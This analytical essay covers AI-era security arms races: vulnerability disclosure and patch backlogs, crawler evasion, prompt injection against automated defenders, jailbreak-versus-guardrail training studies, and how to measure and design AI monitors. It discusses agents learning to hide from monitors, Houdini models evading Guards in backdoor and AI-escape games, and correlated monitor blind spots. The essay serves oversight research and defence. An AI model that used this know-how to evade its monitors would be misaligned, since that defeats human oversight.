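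Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers less time to repair a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. The wait after a report falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The old limit was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic now sees such repeat discoveries more often as models improve, so keeping a flaw quiet protects users for less time. The company allows longer for repairs that can't be rushed, such as those to critical infrastructure. Whether the change helps depends on whether maintainers can make repairs in time, since publishing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look.

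### The contest in late 2026

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded security flaws in 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count reached 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing accounts for little of it, since VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the flaws to Anthropic.

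Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has stayed steady while the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has risen from about 700 to about 1,400. Google, which keeps a much shorter list, counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026). Its researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to work out what published repairs fix, because this is easier than discovering a new flaw.

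Attackers can exploit newly published flaws very quickly. In November, more than a hundred flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, became public. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the unpatched program in seven countries, and that attackers were exploiting five of the new flaws within 24 hours of their listing in the public catalogue. The decoys don't measure how many clinics attackers harmed, but a clinic that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

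The obvious response is to install patches faster, but there are now far more to install. Microsoft released more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that attackers were already exploiting only one of these flaws, and that security experts warned that such large batches strain the people who have to install them.

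Repairs can also break things. If each repair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious fault at a given company, a batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of causing at least one, and a batch of 1,400 has about a 75% chance. Several large organisations had outages in mid-November, including the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies involved said they had no evidence that the outages were connected.

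A company therefore has to decide which fixes are urgent. Attackers only ever exploit about one flaw in seventy, so the company can install fixes for flaws under attack within hours and roll out the rest in stages, as CrowdStrike began doing with its updates after its 2024 outage. The slower group still needs a deadline, because nobody knows exactly which flaws attackers will choose.

### When the defender is the way in

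In late October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element, and that the thieves needed no AI for the other steps.

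An automated defender is an especially attractive target because it may need to read a company's source code, run programs and install changes on thousands of machines, and anyone who hijacks it can do the same. It also has to read material that attackers write, such as suspicious files and false bug reports, any of which could contain a prompt injection. The owner can limit the damage by having one system search the code without being able to change it, and another install repairs that a person or a separate check has approved. Waiting for approval slows repairs, so the owner might exempt small changes that are easy to reverse.

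### Hidden flaws and known flaws

Finding more flaws can reduce danger and lengthen the backlog at the same time, and a calculation with invented figures helps explain why. Suppose programmers add 100 new flaws a month to a large body of software. Each month, defenders find 8% of the hidden flaws and repair 10% of the flaws they know about, while attackers find 2% of the hidden flaws.

The number of hidden flaws settles at 1,000, where the 10% that people find each month equals the 100 that arrive. Attackers are then the first to find 20 flaws a month, and defenders the first to find 80. The backlog of known flaws settles at 800, where repairs also number 80 a month.

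In general, let *A* be the number of new flaws a month, *d* and *a* the shares of hidden flaws that defenders and attackers find, and *r* the share of known flaws that defenders repair. Then

hidden flaws = *A* / (*d* + *a*)

attackers' first finds = *Aa* / (*d* + *a*)

known flaws awaiting repair = *Ad* / ((*d* + *a*)*r*).

| | Hidden flaws | Attackers' first finds a month | Known flaws awaiting repair |
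|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 1,000 | 20 | 800 |
| Defenders find twice as fast | 556 | 11 | 889 |
| Both sides find twice as fast | 500 | 20 | 800 |
| Defenders find and repair twice as fast | 556 | 11 | 444 |

If only the defenders improve, attackers' first finds fall by almost half, while the backlog grows by about 11%. If both sides double their speed, attackers still find 20 a month. Someone who tracked only that figure would miss that both sides had improved, as would someone who tracked only attack success rates in an arms race.

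The totals take time to settle. Defenders find 160 flaws instead of 80 in the first month after doubling their speed, because the hidden stock is still large. Monthly finds then fall towards 89. The backlog climbs to about 1,050 in the eighth month before falling to 889. Part of the surge in recorded flaws in 2026 may be similarly temporary, as better tools work through decades of old code. It could also come from flaws in new code. If old code is the cause, the monthly count should eventually fall even though defenders keep searching just as hard.

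The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally serious and easy to find, that repairs introduce no new flaws, and that every user installs repairs immediately. It also assumes that defenders can repair a fixed share of the backlog however large it grows, but volunteers who maintain a program are more likely to have a fixed number of hours. If they could repair at most 80 flaws a month, doubling the finding rate would make the backlog grow by about nine a month indefinitely. Glasswing looks more like this case, which is a reason to spend some of the money for finding flaws on reviewing and repairing them.

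The most doubtful assumption is that a flaw becomes safe once defenders know about it. Suppose instead that attackers learn to exploit a certain share of the known flaws each month. The chance that they learn to exploit a flaw before defenders repair it is that share divided by the sum of the share and the 10% repair rate.

| Known flaws that attackers learn to exploit each month | New flaws attackers can use a month, original rates | The same after defenders find twice as fast |
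|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 11 |
| 2% | 33 | 26 |
| 10% | 60 | 56 |
| 50% | 87 | 85 |

In the 2% row, known flaws stay secret and attackers rediscover them at the same rate as hidden ones. The lower rows are closer to what happens after publication. When attackers are as quick as those who attacked OpenEMR, finding flaws faster hardly helps, and only faster repair does much good.

### When attackers' abilities grow too

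Defenders and attackers in this calculation work at fixed speeds, so the totals always return to the same level after a disturbance. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a race in which both sides' abilities grow. The two researchers work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the views are their own. Let *a* now stand for the attackers' capability and *P* for the protection that defenders have built up by removing or hardening whatever attackers could exploit. Then

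rate of change of *a* = *a*(*μ*e^(−*θP*) − *δ*)

rate of change of *P* = *π* − *ξa*.

Without protection, attackers' capability would grow at rate *μ*, and it loses value at rate *δ* as their methods go out of date. More protection slows the growth, with strength *θ*, because it leaves attackers fewer targets worth the effort. Defenders add protection at rate *π*, while each unit of attackers' capability creates new weaknesses at rate *ξ*.

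The two sides balance when *a* = *π*/*ξ* and protection is just strong enough for the attackers' growth to equal their losses. Suppose that defenders can close 50 openings a month and each unit of capability creates five, so the balance is at a capability of 10. If attackers start slightly lower, at 9, they create 45 openings, so protection builds up, their capability shrinks and defenders get further ahead. If they start at 11, they create 55, so protection declines and their capability grows faster and faster. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, because a small disturbance leads to either containment or a runaway race.

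Nagaraj and Lee also compare the costs of two kinds of defence. Detection has to keep up with the attackers, so its cost rises with their capability. If detection costs $1 million a year at first, attackers' capability grows at a yearly rate *g*, and the defender discounts future costs at a yearly rate *ρ*, the total cost in today's money is

$1 million / (*ρ* − *g*).

With *ρ* at 10%, the total is $10 million if attackers' skill stays constant, $20 million if it grows by 5% a year and $100 million if it grows by 9%. If it grows by 10% or more, the total has no limit. Removing a dangerous ability altogether, for example by deleting a destructive tool or withdrawing a password, costs the same however skilled attackers become.

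The comparison is useful, but it probably exaggerates the cost of detection. The formula holds the price of a given amount of detection constant, but the AI progress that helps attackers also makes detection cheaper. If the price falls at a yearly rate *h*, the denominator becomes *ρ* − *g* + *h*. If attackers improve by 50% a year and the price of detection falls just as fast, tracking them costs no more than tracking attackers who don't improve. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and have not fitted the model to real attacks, so we can't use it to predict whether software security is heading for containment or a runaway race.

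Their advice to remove abilities is sound under either outcome, but it only applies to abilities an agent doesn't need. The owner of an agent that summarises documents can take away its permission to delete them and lose nothing. An agent that manages backups needs that permission, so its owner has to rely on detection, spare copies or a person's approval.

### Web crawlers and blocking tools

Some contests, such as the one between websites and web crawlers, have no limited supply of flaws to find and fix. Web crawlers are programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. AI companies use them to collect training data and to answer users' questions. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should not visit, but a crawler can ignore it.

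Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced a tool called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. When it detects a crawler that ignores a site's instructions, it adds hidden links to AI-written pages. People don't see the links, but a crawler may follow them and waste time on pages of no use to it. A visitor that goes several links deep is almost certainly a crawler, and identifying it this way helps Cloudflare recognise it elsewhere.

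Cloudflare chose decoys partly because an operator whose crawler is blocked learns that it needs a new disguise. Li and Zhu describe a similar choice for a defender who finds an intruder on a network. Isolating the affected machine limits the damage but may reveal that the intruder has been detected, while letting the intruder continue in a controlled setting gives the defender time to learn the intruder's goal. Cloudflare's decoys work only until operators learn to recognise them, so they probably delay the operators' response more than they prevent it.

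In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers as an ordinary browser after websites had blocked its declared ones. Perplexity denied this and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The same month, Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts software projects, reported that crawlers could now solve the puzzles set by Anubis, a tool that makes each visitor's computer do a small calculation before it can load a page.

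Anubis gives each visitor a computational puzzle that is trivial for one reader but meant to be expensive for a crawler that visits millions of pages. If each puzzle took one second, a crawler would need about 2,800 hours of computing to visit ten million pages, which would cost around $140 at five cents an hour. That may be too little to deter it. A harder puzzle would cost crawlers more, but it would also make people with old phones wait longer.

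### What could end the race

Software flaws don't breed, which gives defenders an advantage they lack against pests. If people remove 99% of a whitefly population, the rest can restore it within a few generations, but the number of flaws in a program rises only when somebody adds more. Once users install a repair, it also works against every attacker who would have used that flaw. In the earlier example, if programmers stopped adding flaws, the hidden stock would halve about every seven months and fall from 1,000 to about one in five and a half years. The real decline would be slower, because both sides find the easy flaws first.

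Most programs keep changing, so the number of new flaws matters more than anything else in the calculation. All three totals are proportional to *A*. If defenders used the same AI tools to check code before release and caught 90% of the new flaws, the hidden stock would settle at 100, attackers would find two a month before defenders did, and only 80 known flaws would await repair. Defenders have an advantage here because they can usually examine new code before attackers see it. Faster searching after release also reduces the number of flaws attackers find first, but adds to the maintainers' backlog.

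A crawler's operator, by contrast, can always produce another disguise, so blocking disguises doesn't use up the supply. Such a race is more likely to end because one side no longer gains from it. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge crawlers for each page. This gives operators a reason to stop evading blocks, but only while the blocks are good enough to make evasion cost more than paying.

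Jailbreaks and prompt injections seem more like the crawlers' disguises than like software flaws, because an attacker can keep rewording a request, and retraining a model against one wording may not stop the next. An owner who defends against them should budget for continual updates and remove any ability the protected agent doesn't need.

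## Measure who is gaining after deployment

An owner who pays for continual updates needs to know whether they are working, and the number of alarms is a poor guide. Suppose a company's agents attempted 100 harmful actions in January and its monitor caught 90 of them. In June the monitor caught 45. The agents may have attempted only 50 harmful actions, with the monitor still catching 90%, which would be good news. Or they may have attempted 100 again, with the monitor catching fewer than half because someone had raised its threshold or because the agents had learned to hide. The company would then be missing 55 harmful actions a month instead of 10, but it couldn't tell that from the number of alarms alone.

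### How Fenner separated the causes

Biologists who studied myxomatosis had a similar problem. If fewer infected wild rabbits died each year, the virus might have become milder or the rabbits more resistant. Frank Fenner and his successors separated these causes by holding either the virus or the rabbits constant while they measured changes in the other. To measure the virus's severity, they infected laboratory rabbits of the same species, whose ancestors had not been through the epidemics. To measure the wild rabbits' resistance, they caught some and infected them with a standard strain. They also kept the strain released in 1950 so later researchers could repeat the original test. In their 2015 review, Kerr and colleagues credit the stored virus and the laboratory rabbits with making the releases such important experiments.

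Both standards caused problems. KM13, the mild strain used at Lake Urana, killed 88% of unselected rabbits in early trials. As wild rabbits became more resistant, it killed so few of them that researchers could hardly detect further change and had to switch to deadlier strains. But results from different strains are not directly comparable.

*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, by Brian Cooke, Patrick Taggart and Kandarp Patel, explains how J. M. Rendel measured the virus's virulence and the rabbits' resistance on a single scale in 1971. The scale is based on the bell curve, with zero for an imaginary virus that kills half of unselected rabbits. The KM13 strain kills 88% of unselected rabbits. It scores 1.2, because 88% of a bell curve lies below a point 1.2 standard deviations above its middle. Trials that compared KM13 with the 1950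 strain put the 1950 strain at 3.4. In 1961 the 1950 strain killed 71% of a group of rabbits from Ouyen, in Victoria. On the bell curve 71% corresponds to 0.55, so the rabbits' resistance was 3.4 − 0.55, or 2.85. By the same arithmetic, KM13 would have killed only about 5% of them.

The scale works only if researchers test some rabbits with both the old strain and its replacement, to link the two sets of results. Even then, the later rabbits mostly faced deadlier strains, so a mistake in a strain's score could look like a change in the rabbits. Cooke and colleagues therefore checked their results against counts of wild rabbits. Rabbit numbers recovered as measured resistance rose, and fell again after the rabbit flea arrived. This gives the results some support, though many other things affect rabbit numbers.

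During the trials that Kerr and colleagues published in 2022, their supplier of laboratory rabbits changed. They expected no difference between the two lines of rabbits, but they included a control virus from 1993 that had previously killed in 11.7 days on average. It took 16.5 days to kill the new rabbits. They then infected both lines with the same eight viruses at the same time. One virus, from Coomandook in South Australia, took 16.3 days on average to kill the old line and 24 days to kill the new one. Without the control, the researchers might have reported that recent viruses were milder than they were.

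Researchers largely stopped testing wild rabbits for resistance to myxomatosis in the 1990s, partly out of concern for animal welfare and partly because their attention had shifted to rabbit haemorrhagic disease. Cooke and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that nobody had measured resistance for almost thirty years, so they could not say whether it had since risen or fallen, even though rabbit control is worth over A$1 billion a year to Australian farming.

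The records also don't settle whether the virus and the rabbits were in an arms race. Kerr and colleagues say they were. Cooke and colleagues object that an arms race would have raised resistance steadily, not in two bursts. A direct test would infect wild rabbits from 1955, 1970 and 1990 with viruses from each of those years, but nobody could store the rabbits.

### Opponents from the past and the future

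Many bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, survive freezing. Researchers can thaw old samples and run a *time-shift experiment*, which tests each side against opponents from its past, present and future. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that testing only contemporaries can hide changes in both sides, because each side's improvements offset the other's.

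*Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which a bacterium and a phage evolved together in the laboratory. Phages from about 14 bacterial generations later infected more of the bacteria than contemporary phages did, and phages from about 14 generations earlier infected fewer. The trend continued over longer intervals, and such a steady rise in infection from past to future phages is characteristic of an arms race.

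Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, found a different pattern in water fleas and a bacterium that sterilises them, both of which leave dormant stages in pond mud. They took two cores of mud from a Belgian pond and cut them into layers, each covering about two to four years. They revived fleas and parasites from up to 39 years earlier and exposed the fleas to parasites from the same layer, the layer below (older) and the layer above (more recent). On average, parasites from the same layer infected 65% of the fleas, compared with 55% for those from the layer below and 57% for those from the layer above.

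In an arms race, the parasites from the future would have done best. A peak in the present suggests cycling, in which parasites adapt to the fleas common at the time and lose that advantage when other fleas replace them. The evidence is only moderately strong. The peak was clear in the core where the researchers revived three parasites per layer. They found no significant average effect in the core with one parasite per layer, though a single stored sample may represent its period badly.

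The rate at which parasites infected fleas from their own time showed no overall trend. But later parasites produced more spores and reduced the fleas' breeding more, so each infection did more damage. The owner of a monitor should likewise record both how many attacks succeed and how much harm those attacks do.

Short comparisons cannot distinguish an arms race from a cycle. In a simple model that Gandon and colleagues use, the strategies on both sides rise and fall over a cycle of length *T*, and the parasite follows the host after a delay *L*. If researchers take parasites from a time *D* later than the hosts, then

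infection rate = ½ + *k* cos(2π(*D* − *L*)/*T*),

where *k* is the size of the swings. With a cycle of 12 months, a delay of 3 months and *k* = 0.3, the model gives these rates:

| When the parasites lived | Infection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 months before the hosts | 20% |
| Same time | 50% |
| 3 months after | 80% |
| 6 months after | 50% |
| 9 months after | 20% |
| 12 months after | 50% |

If only the parasites in the top three rows were tested, the steady rise would look like an arms race. Comparing contemporary parasites with those from exactly a year later would show no change. The swings also shrink to about 40% of their true size if each side's sample combines six months, and they disappear if it combines twelve.

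In the model, the parasites can do best against fleas from their own time only if they lag behind the fleas by less than a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues infer that the pond's parasites followed the fleas closely and had an advantage in adapting, such as faster breeding or more genetic variation.

An arms race can also turn into a cycle. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) reports that the race between the laboratory bacterium and its phage slowed over time while cycling became more important, probably because being able to resist or infect many different opponents had growing drawbacks. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* reports that the longer experiment ran for sixty rounds. Outside the laboratory, *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes phages on horse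 chestnut leaves that were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier.

Gandon and colleagues also describe a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose antibodies in 1991 neutralised the patient's virus from 1990 but not the one from 1977. A monitor whose owner keeps retraining it on recent attacks could similarly lose its defences against old ones. Guarding against every past attack may eventually cause too many false alarms, so an arms race in a monitor's first few months is weak evidence of what will happen in its second year.

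### Freeze both sides and test every pair

Software is easier to store than bacteria. An owner can keep a dated copy of each monitor with its instructions and threshold, each policed agent with its tools, and each red-team agent. The owner also needs to keep a copy of the program that decides whether an attack succeeded, because if that program became stricter about what counts as success, the defence would seem to have improved. The owner can't store outside attackers but can record what they tried. Recorded attacks don't adapt to the monitor, so replaying them makes the monitor look stronger than it is.

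*DARWIN* (2026) describes a full comparison, with attackers and guards saved at seven stages of training and every attacker run against every guard. Comparing the attackers against one fixed guard measures the attackers' progress, and comparing the guards against one fixed attacker measures the guards' progress. Testing successive defenders against a single kind of attack measures only the defenders' progress. For example, OpenAI reports that one class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain for the defence, but the test doesn't measure how much attackers improved in the meantime.

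*FORK* (2026) shows how much the full comparison can add. It trained an attacker and a guardrail, a system that protects an AI agent, in alternating rounds. The guardrail improved: averaged over all the saved attackers, the attack success rate fell from 51.0% against the original guardrail to 32.7% after two updates. Testing only the newest attacker against the guardrail it had just trained against would have hidden this improvement, because the attackers kept finding ways to make up for it. Their success rates in three successive rounds were 37.5%, 35.9% and 39.1%. The agent still completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of harmless tasks, so the guardrail had not improved simply by blocking more.

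Older attackers were sometimes more dangerous than the newest one. The third of the four attackers did best against the three oldest guardrails, and the second did best against the fourth oldest. An owner who kept only the newest attacker would have underestimated the danger to those guardrails. But all these tests used the 65 tasks from training, so they don't show how the guardrails would do on unfamiliar tasks.

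A very strong defender is a poor test of attackers, much as KM13 became a poor test of rabbits. In *CoER* (2026), six attackers succeeded between 0.18% and 0.47% of the time against the finished defender, too narrow a range to reveal much about their relative skill. Against a defender that had skipped one stage of training, their success rates ranged from 15% to 31%. Against an untrained defender, the attacker's success rate rose from 39% before training to 50% after learning from examples and 66% after reinforcement learning. The owner should therefore also keep some weak defenders for testing. Raj and Deb also suggest measuring the ends of the scale by testing attackers against a model with no defence, and defenders with users who mean no harm.

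Each round of tests should repeat at least one attacker-defender pairing from an earlier round. If January's attacker succeeded against January's defender 20% of the time, and the same two copies are retested and the attacker now succeeds 12% of the time, something in the test has changed, such as a tool or the scorer. The repeated pairing serves the same purpose as the 1993 virus in the rabbit trials.

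The amount of testing is manageable. If each side has twelve saved versions, adding one more to each creates 25 new pairings. At 500 attempts per pairing, the total is 12,500 attempts, and a measured rate of 20% would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. With only 50 attempts per pairing, the margin would be about 11 points.

The owner should also keep some attacks out of training, as *DARWIN* does with whole families of attacks. *DARWIN*'s attacker beat two sets of published defenders at least 92% of the time, even though other researchers had trained those defenders against attackers that learn.

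### Find what the monitor misses

Frozen copies measure ability, but the owner also needs to know how the monitor performs in daily use. The owner can plant known cases, such as a test agent that tries to send out a file of fake customer records. Because the owner knows how many cases were planted, the catch rate is easy to calculate. Reusing the same cases each month reveals changes in the monitor, while new cases based on recent evasions test whether it is keeping up. With 200 cases and a catch rate of 90%, chance alone can move the result by about four percentage points either way.

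The owner cannot use planted cases to measure how much real misconduct there is. The owner needs a *held-out monitor* for that, whose verdicts never affect training, even indirectly through engineers.

The two monitors together also allow an estimate of the total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping it twice and counting the animals they catch both times. Applied to violations that people have confirmed, the formula is

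estimated total = (caught by main monitor × caught by held-out monitor) / caught by both.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by main monitor | 60 | 20 |
| Caught by held-out monitor | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by both | 30 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the main monitor catches | 60% | 20% |

In this invented example, the main monitor's catches fell by two-thirds although misconduct stayed the same. The estimate assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If some violations are hard for both to detect, the true total is higher than estimated. The held-out monitor should therefore use a different model and, if possible, different evidence. It becomes less reliable if the owner keeps using its verdicts to choose which models to release, and then needs replacing.

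People will find violations that both monitors miss only if they examine activity that neither has flagged. Suppose reviewers check a random 3,000 of 100,000 unflagged sessions and find no violations. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 session in 1,000 contains a violation, which still allows for up to 100 missed violations. If they instead draw 2,000 of the 3,000 from the riskiest 5,000 sessions and again find nothing, the limit for that group is about 8. The limit for the other 95,000 sessions rises to about 285, which may be acceptable if violations there do little damage.

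These measurements can separate the possible causes of a fall in alarms between January and June:

| Cause | January's monitor, run on June's activity | Current monitor, on the reused planted cases | Held-out monitor's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less misconduct | Flags less than in January | Catches the same share | Fall |
| More lenient monitor | Flags as much as in January | Catches a smaller share | Stay the same |
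| Better evasion | Flags less than in January | Catches the same share | Stay the same |

The table assumes that the amount of activity stays the same and that there is only one cause. Real cases will often have several causes, and the estimated total then helps to work out how much of the fall comes from better conduct.

### An arms race and a cycle

The following invented attack success rates come from two monitors whose owners update them every three months. This is an arms race:

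| | January defender | April defender | July defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| January attacker | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| April attacker | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| July attacker | 90% | 60% | 20% |

And this is cycling:

| | January defender | April defender | July defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| January attacker | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| April attacker | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| July attacker | 5% | 60% | 20% |

The tables differ only in the two corner cells that compare January with July. An owner who tested each version only against opponents from the same month and three months away would get the same results in the arms race and the cycle. The averages can also tell the two apart. In the arms race, the attackers' average success rate rises from 9% in January to 57% in July, while the average success rate against the defenders falls from 57% to 9%. In the cycle, the average is 28% for every attacker and against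 every defender.

Retraining is necessary in the arms race because each update cuts the newest attacker's success rate from 60% to 20%. If updates become too expensive, the owner can remove abilities that the protected agent doesn't need.

In the cycle, retraining on the latest attacks mostly replaces one weakness with another. July's defender stops April's attacker but lets January's succeed 60% of the time. In this case, the owner should add a different policing system. If all three defenders ran together and an attack had to get past each of them, no attacker in the table could succeed more than 5% of the time. But if each defender wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, the three together could wrongly flag up to 0.3%. If that is too many false alarms, the owner can try training one defender on attacks from all three periods.

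A third possibility is that attackers keep improving while new defenders do no better than old ones. In that case, more of the same retraining is unlikely to help, and the owner needs a policing system that relies on different evidence.

Narrowing a monitor's scope is the right response when it still works but does too much collateral harm. Suppose a monitor prevents two incidents a month that would each have cost $5,000 and that nothing else would have stopped. It also raises 1,000 false alarms a month, and each wastes $15 of somebody's time. The monitor saves $10,000 a month and wastes $15,000. If a fifth of the actions it checks account for 90% of the savings and a fifth of the false alarms, limiting it to those actions saves $9,000 and wastes $3,000.

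If the monitor's benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks at any narrower scope, the owner should withdraw it. The owner may also need to stop using the monitor in training if the held-out monitor shows that the policed system is learning to hide. If the problem is in the policed system, the owner can restrict that system instead, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its long-running model.

The owner should set the figures that will trigger each response before seeing any results. The owner should also repeat a surprising test before acting on it, because in a comparison of 49 pairings, two or three will probably seem to have changed by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold. After withdrawing a monitor, the owner can keep it running for a while just to record what it would have blocked. If incidents increase, the owner can then check whether the monitor would have caught them.

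## Design oversight of one AI system by another

When tests show that a policing system is losing, its owner has to redesign it. As with a new system, the owner must decide how capable the *overseer* (the policing system that judges another system's work) needs to be, how much it should differ from the system it oversees, how many overseers to use, what their verdicts may influence and which decisions to leave to people. Biological control suggests an answer to most of these questions. Researchers have also tested most of these choices directly on AI systems, and their results don't always match what biological control suggests.

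### How capable the overseer must be

Overseers are often weaker than the systems they oversee, because the newest model most needs checking and only older models are trusted. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters by treating oversight as a contest between unequal players, in which the Guard tries to catch misconduct and the Houdini tries to get away with it.

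Engels and colleagues had models play both roles against each other and used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings, one per role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Each 400-point difference in Elo rating changes the odds of winning by a factor of ten. Suppose an overseer beats the current version of an agent 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. The overseer would win 74% of the time against a version 200 points better at evasion, and 47% of the time against one 400 points better.

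The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once play was nearly perfect. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. They then studied four games that more closely resemble oversight.

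| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly the killer | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Only the Guard improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | The Houdini improves faster | 10.0% |
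| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Only the Guard improves | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. At this gap, the judge did barely better than chance. The success rates come from straight lines fitted to results from models available in early 2025, and the researchers had to tell the Houdinis to misbehave, so the percentages are not reliable predictions for a real deployment.

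The slopes are more useful because they measure whether extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees, as an owner would want. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helps the overseen system more. This is less worrying than it sounds, because stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but were no better at hiding a working one.

One way to handle a large gap is to use a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the target system. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table applies the formula from Engels and colleagues to a target 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles.

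| Steps in the chain | Success if Guards have a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Success if they have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

If Guards have an advantage, shorter steps let each overseer use it, until the extra chances to fail outweigh the gain. Otherwise a chain only makes things worse, so an owner should find out whether the task favours overseers before building one. The calculation also assumes that a model which passes one check will carry out the next one honestly, but a model that passed by fooling its overseer would be a poor overseer itself.

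Biological control supports the idea that an overseer needs an advantage at one task, not general superiority. The wasp released against New Zealand's stem weevils was good at finding them and laying eggs in them, and this was enough to control them for some years. The weevils' later recovery suggests that an overseer must also keep up as its target changes. The contests run by Engels and colleagues can't test this, because neither side learned from the other. Biology offers no help with chains of oversight, in which each overseen system oversees the next, because nobody uses a defeated pest to control another.

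### How different it must be

A second overseer is useful only for what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general formula. If the miss rates are *p* and *q*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two monitors' mistakes, then

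share missed by both = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, one monitor alone would miss 100. Adding the second would reduce that to 10 if their mistakes were unrelated, but only to 55 at this correlation.

| Each monitor misses | Correlation | Both miss |
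|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

Starting from 5.5%, halving the miss rates helps more than halving the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in practice. They judged whether claims were true using simple classifiers that read the activations of 15 models from five families. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an owner will learn far more by testing a particular pair than by buying overseers from two different companies.

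Models from different companies may be more alike than they look. Their similarity is hard to measure because good models often agree just by both being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Two monitors this similar would jointly miss 5.5%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

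Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' answers to thousands of questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model 67%, though the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

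The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They used only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the trend may not have continued. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in other data. It also found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

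A system is probably a worse judge of its own work than a similar model would be. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that monitors judge work more leniently when they know it is their own than when it is unlabelled. Overseers can also make the same mistakes because they see the same information. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that several judges reading the same document amount to one monitor, so overseers should differ in what they see as well as in their design.

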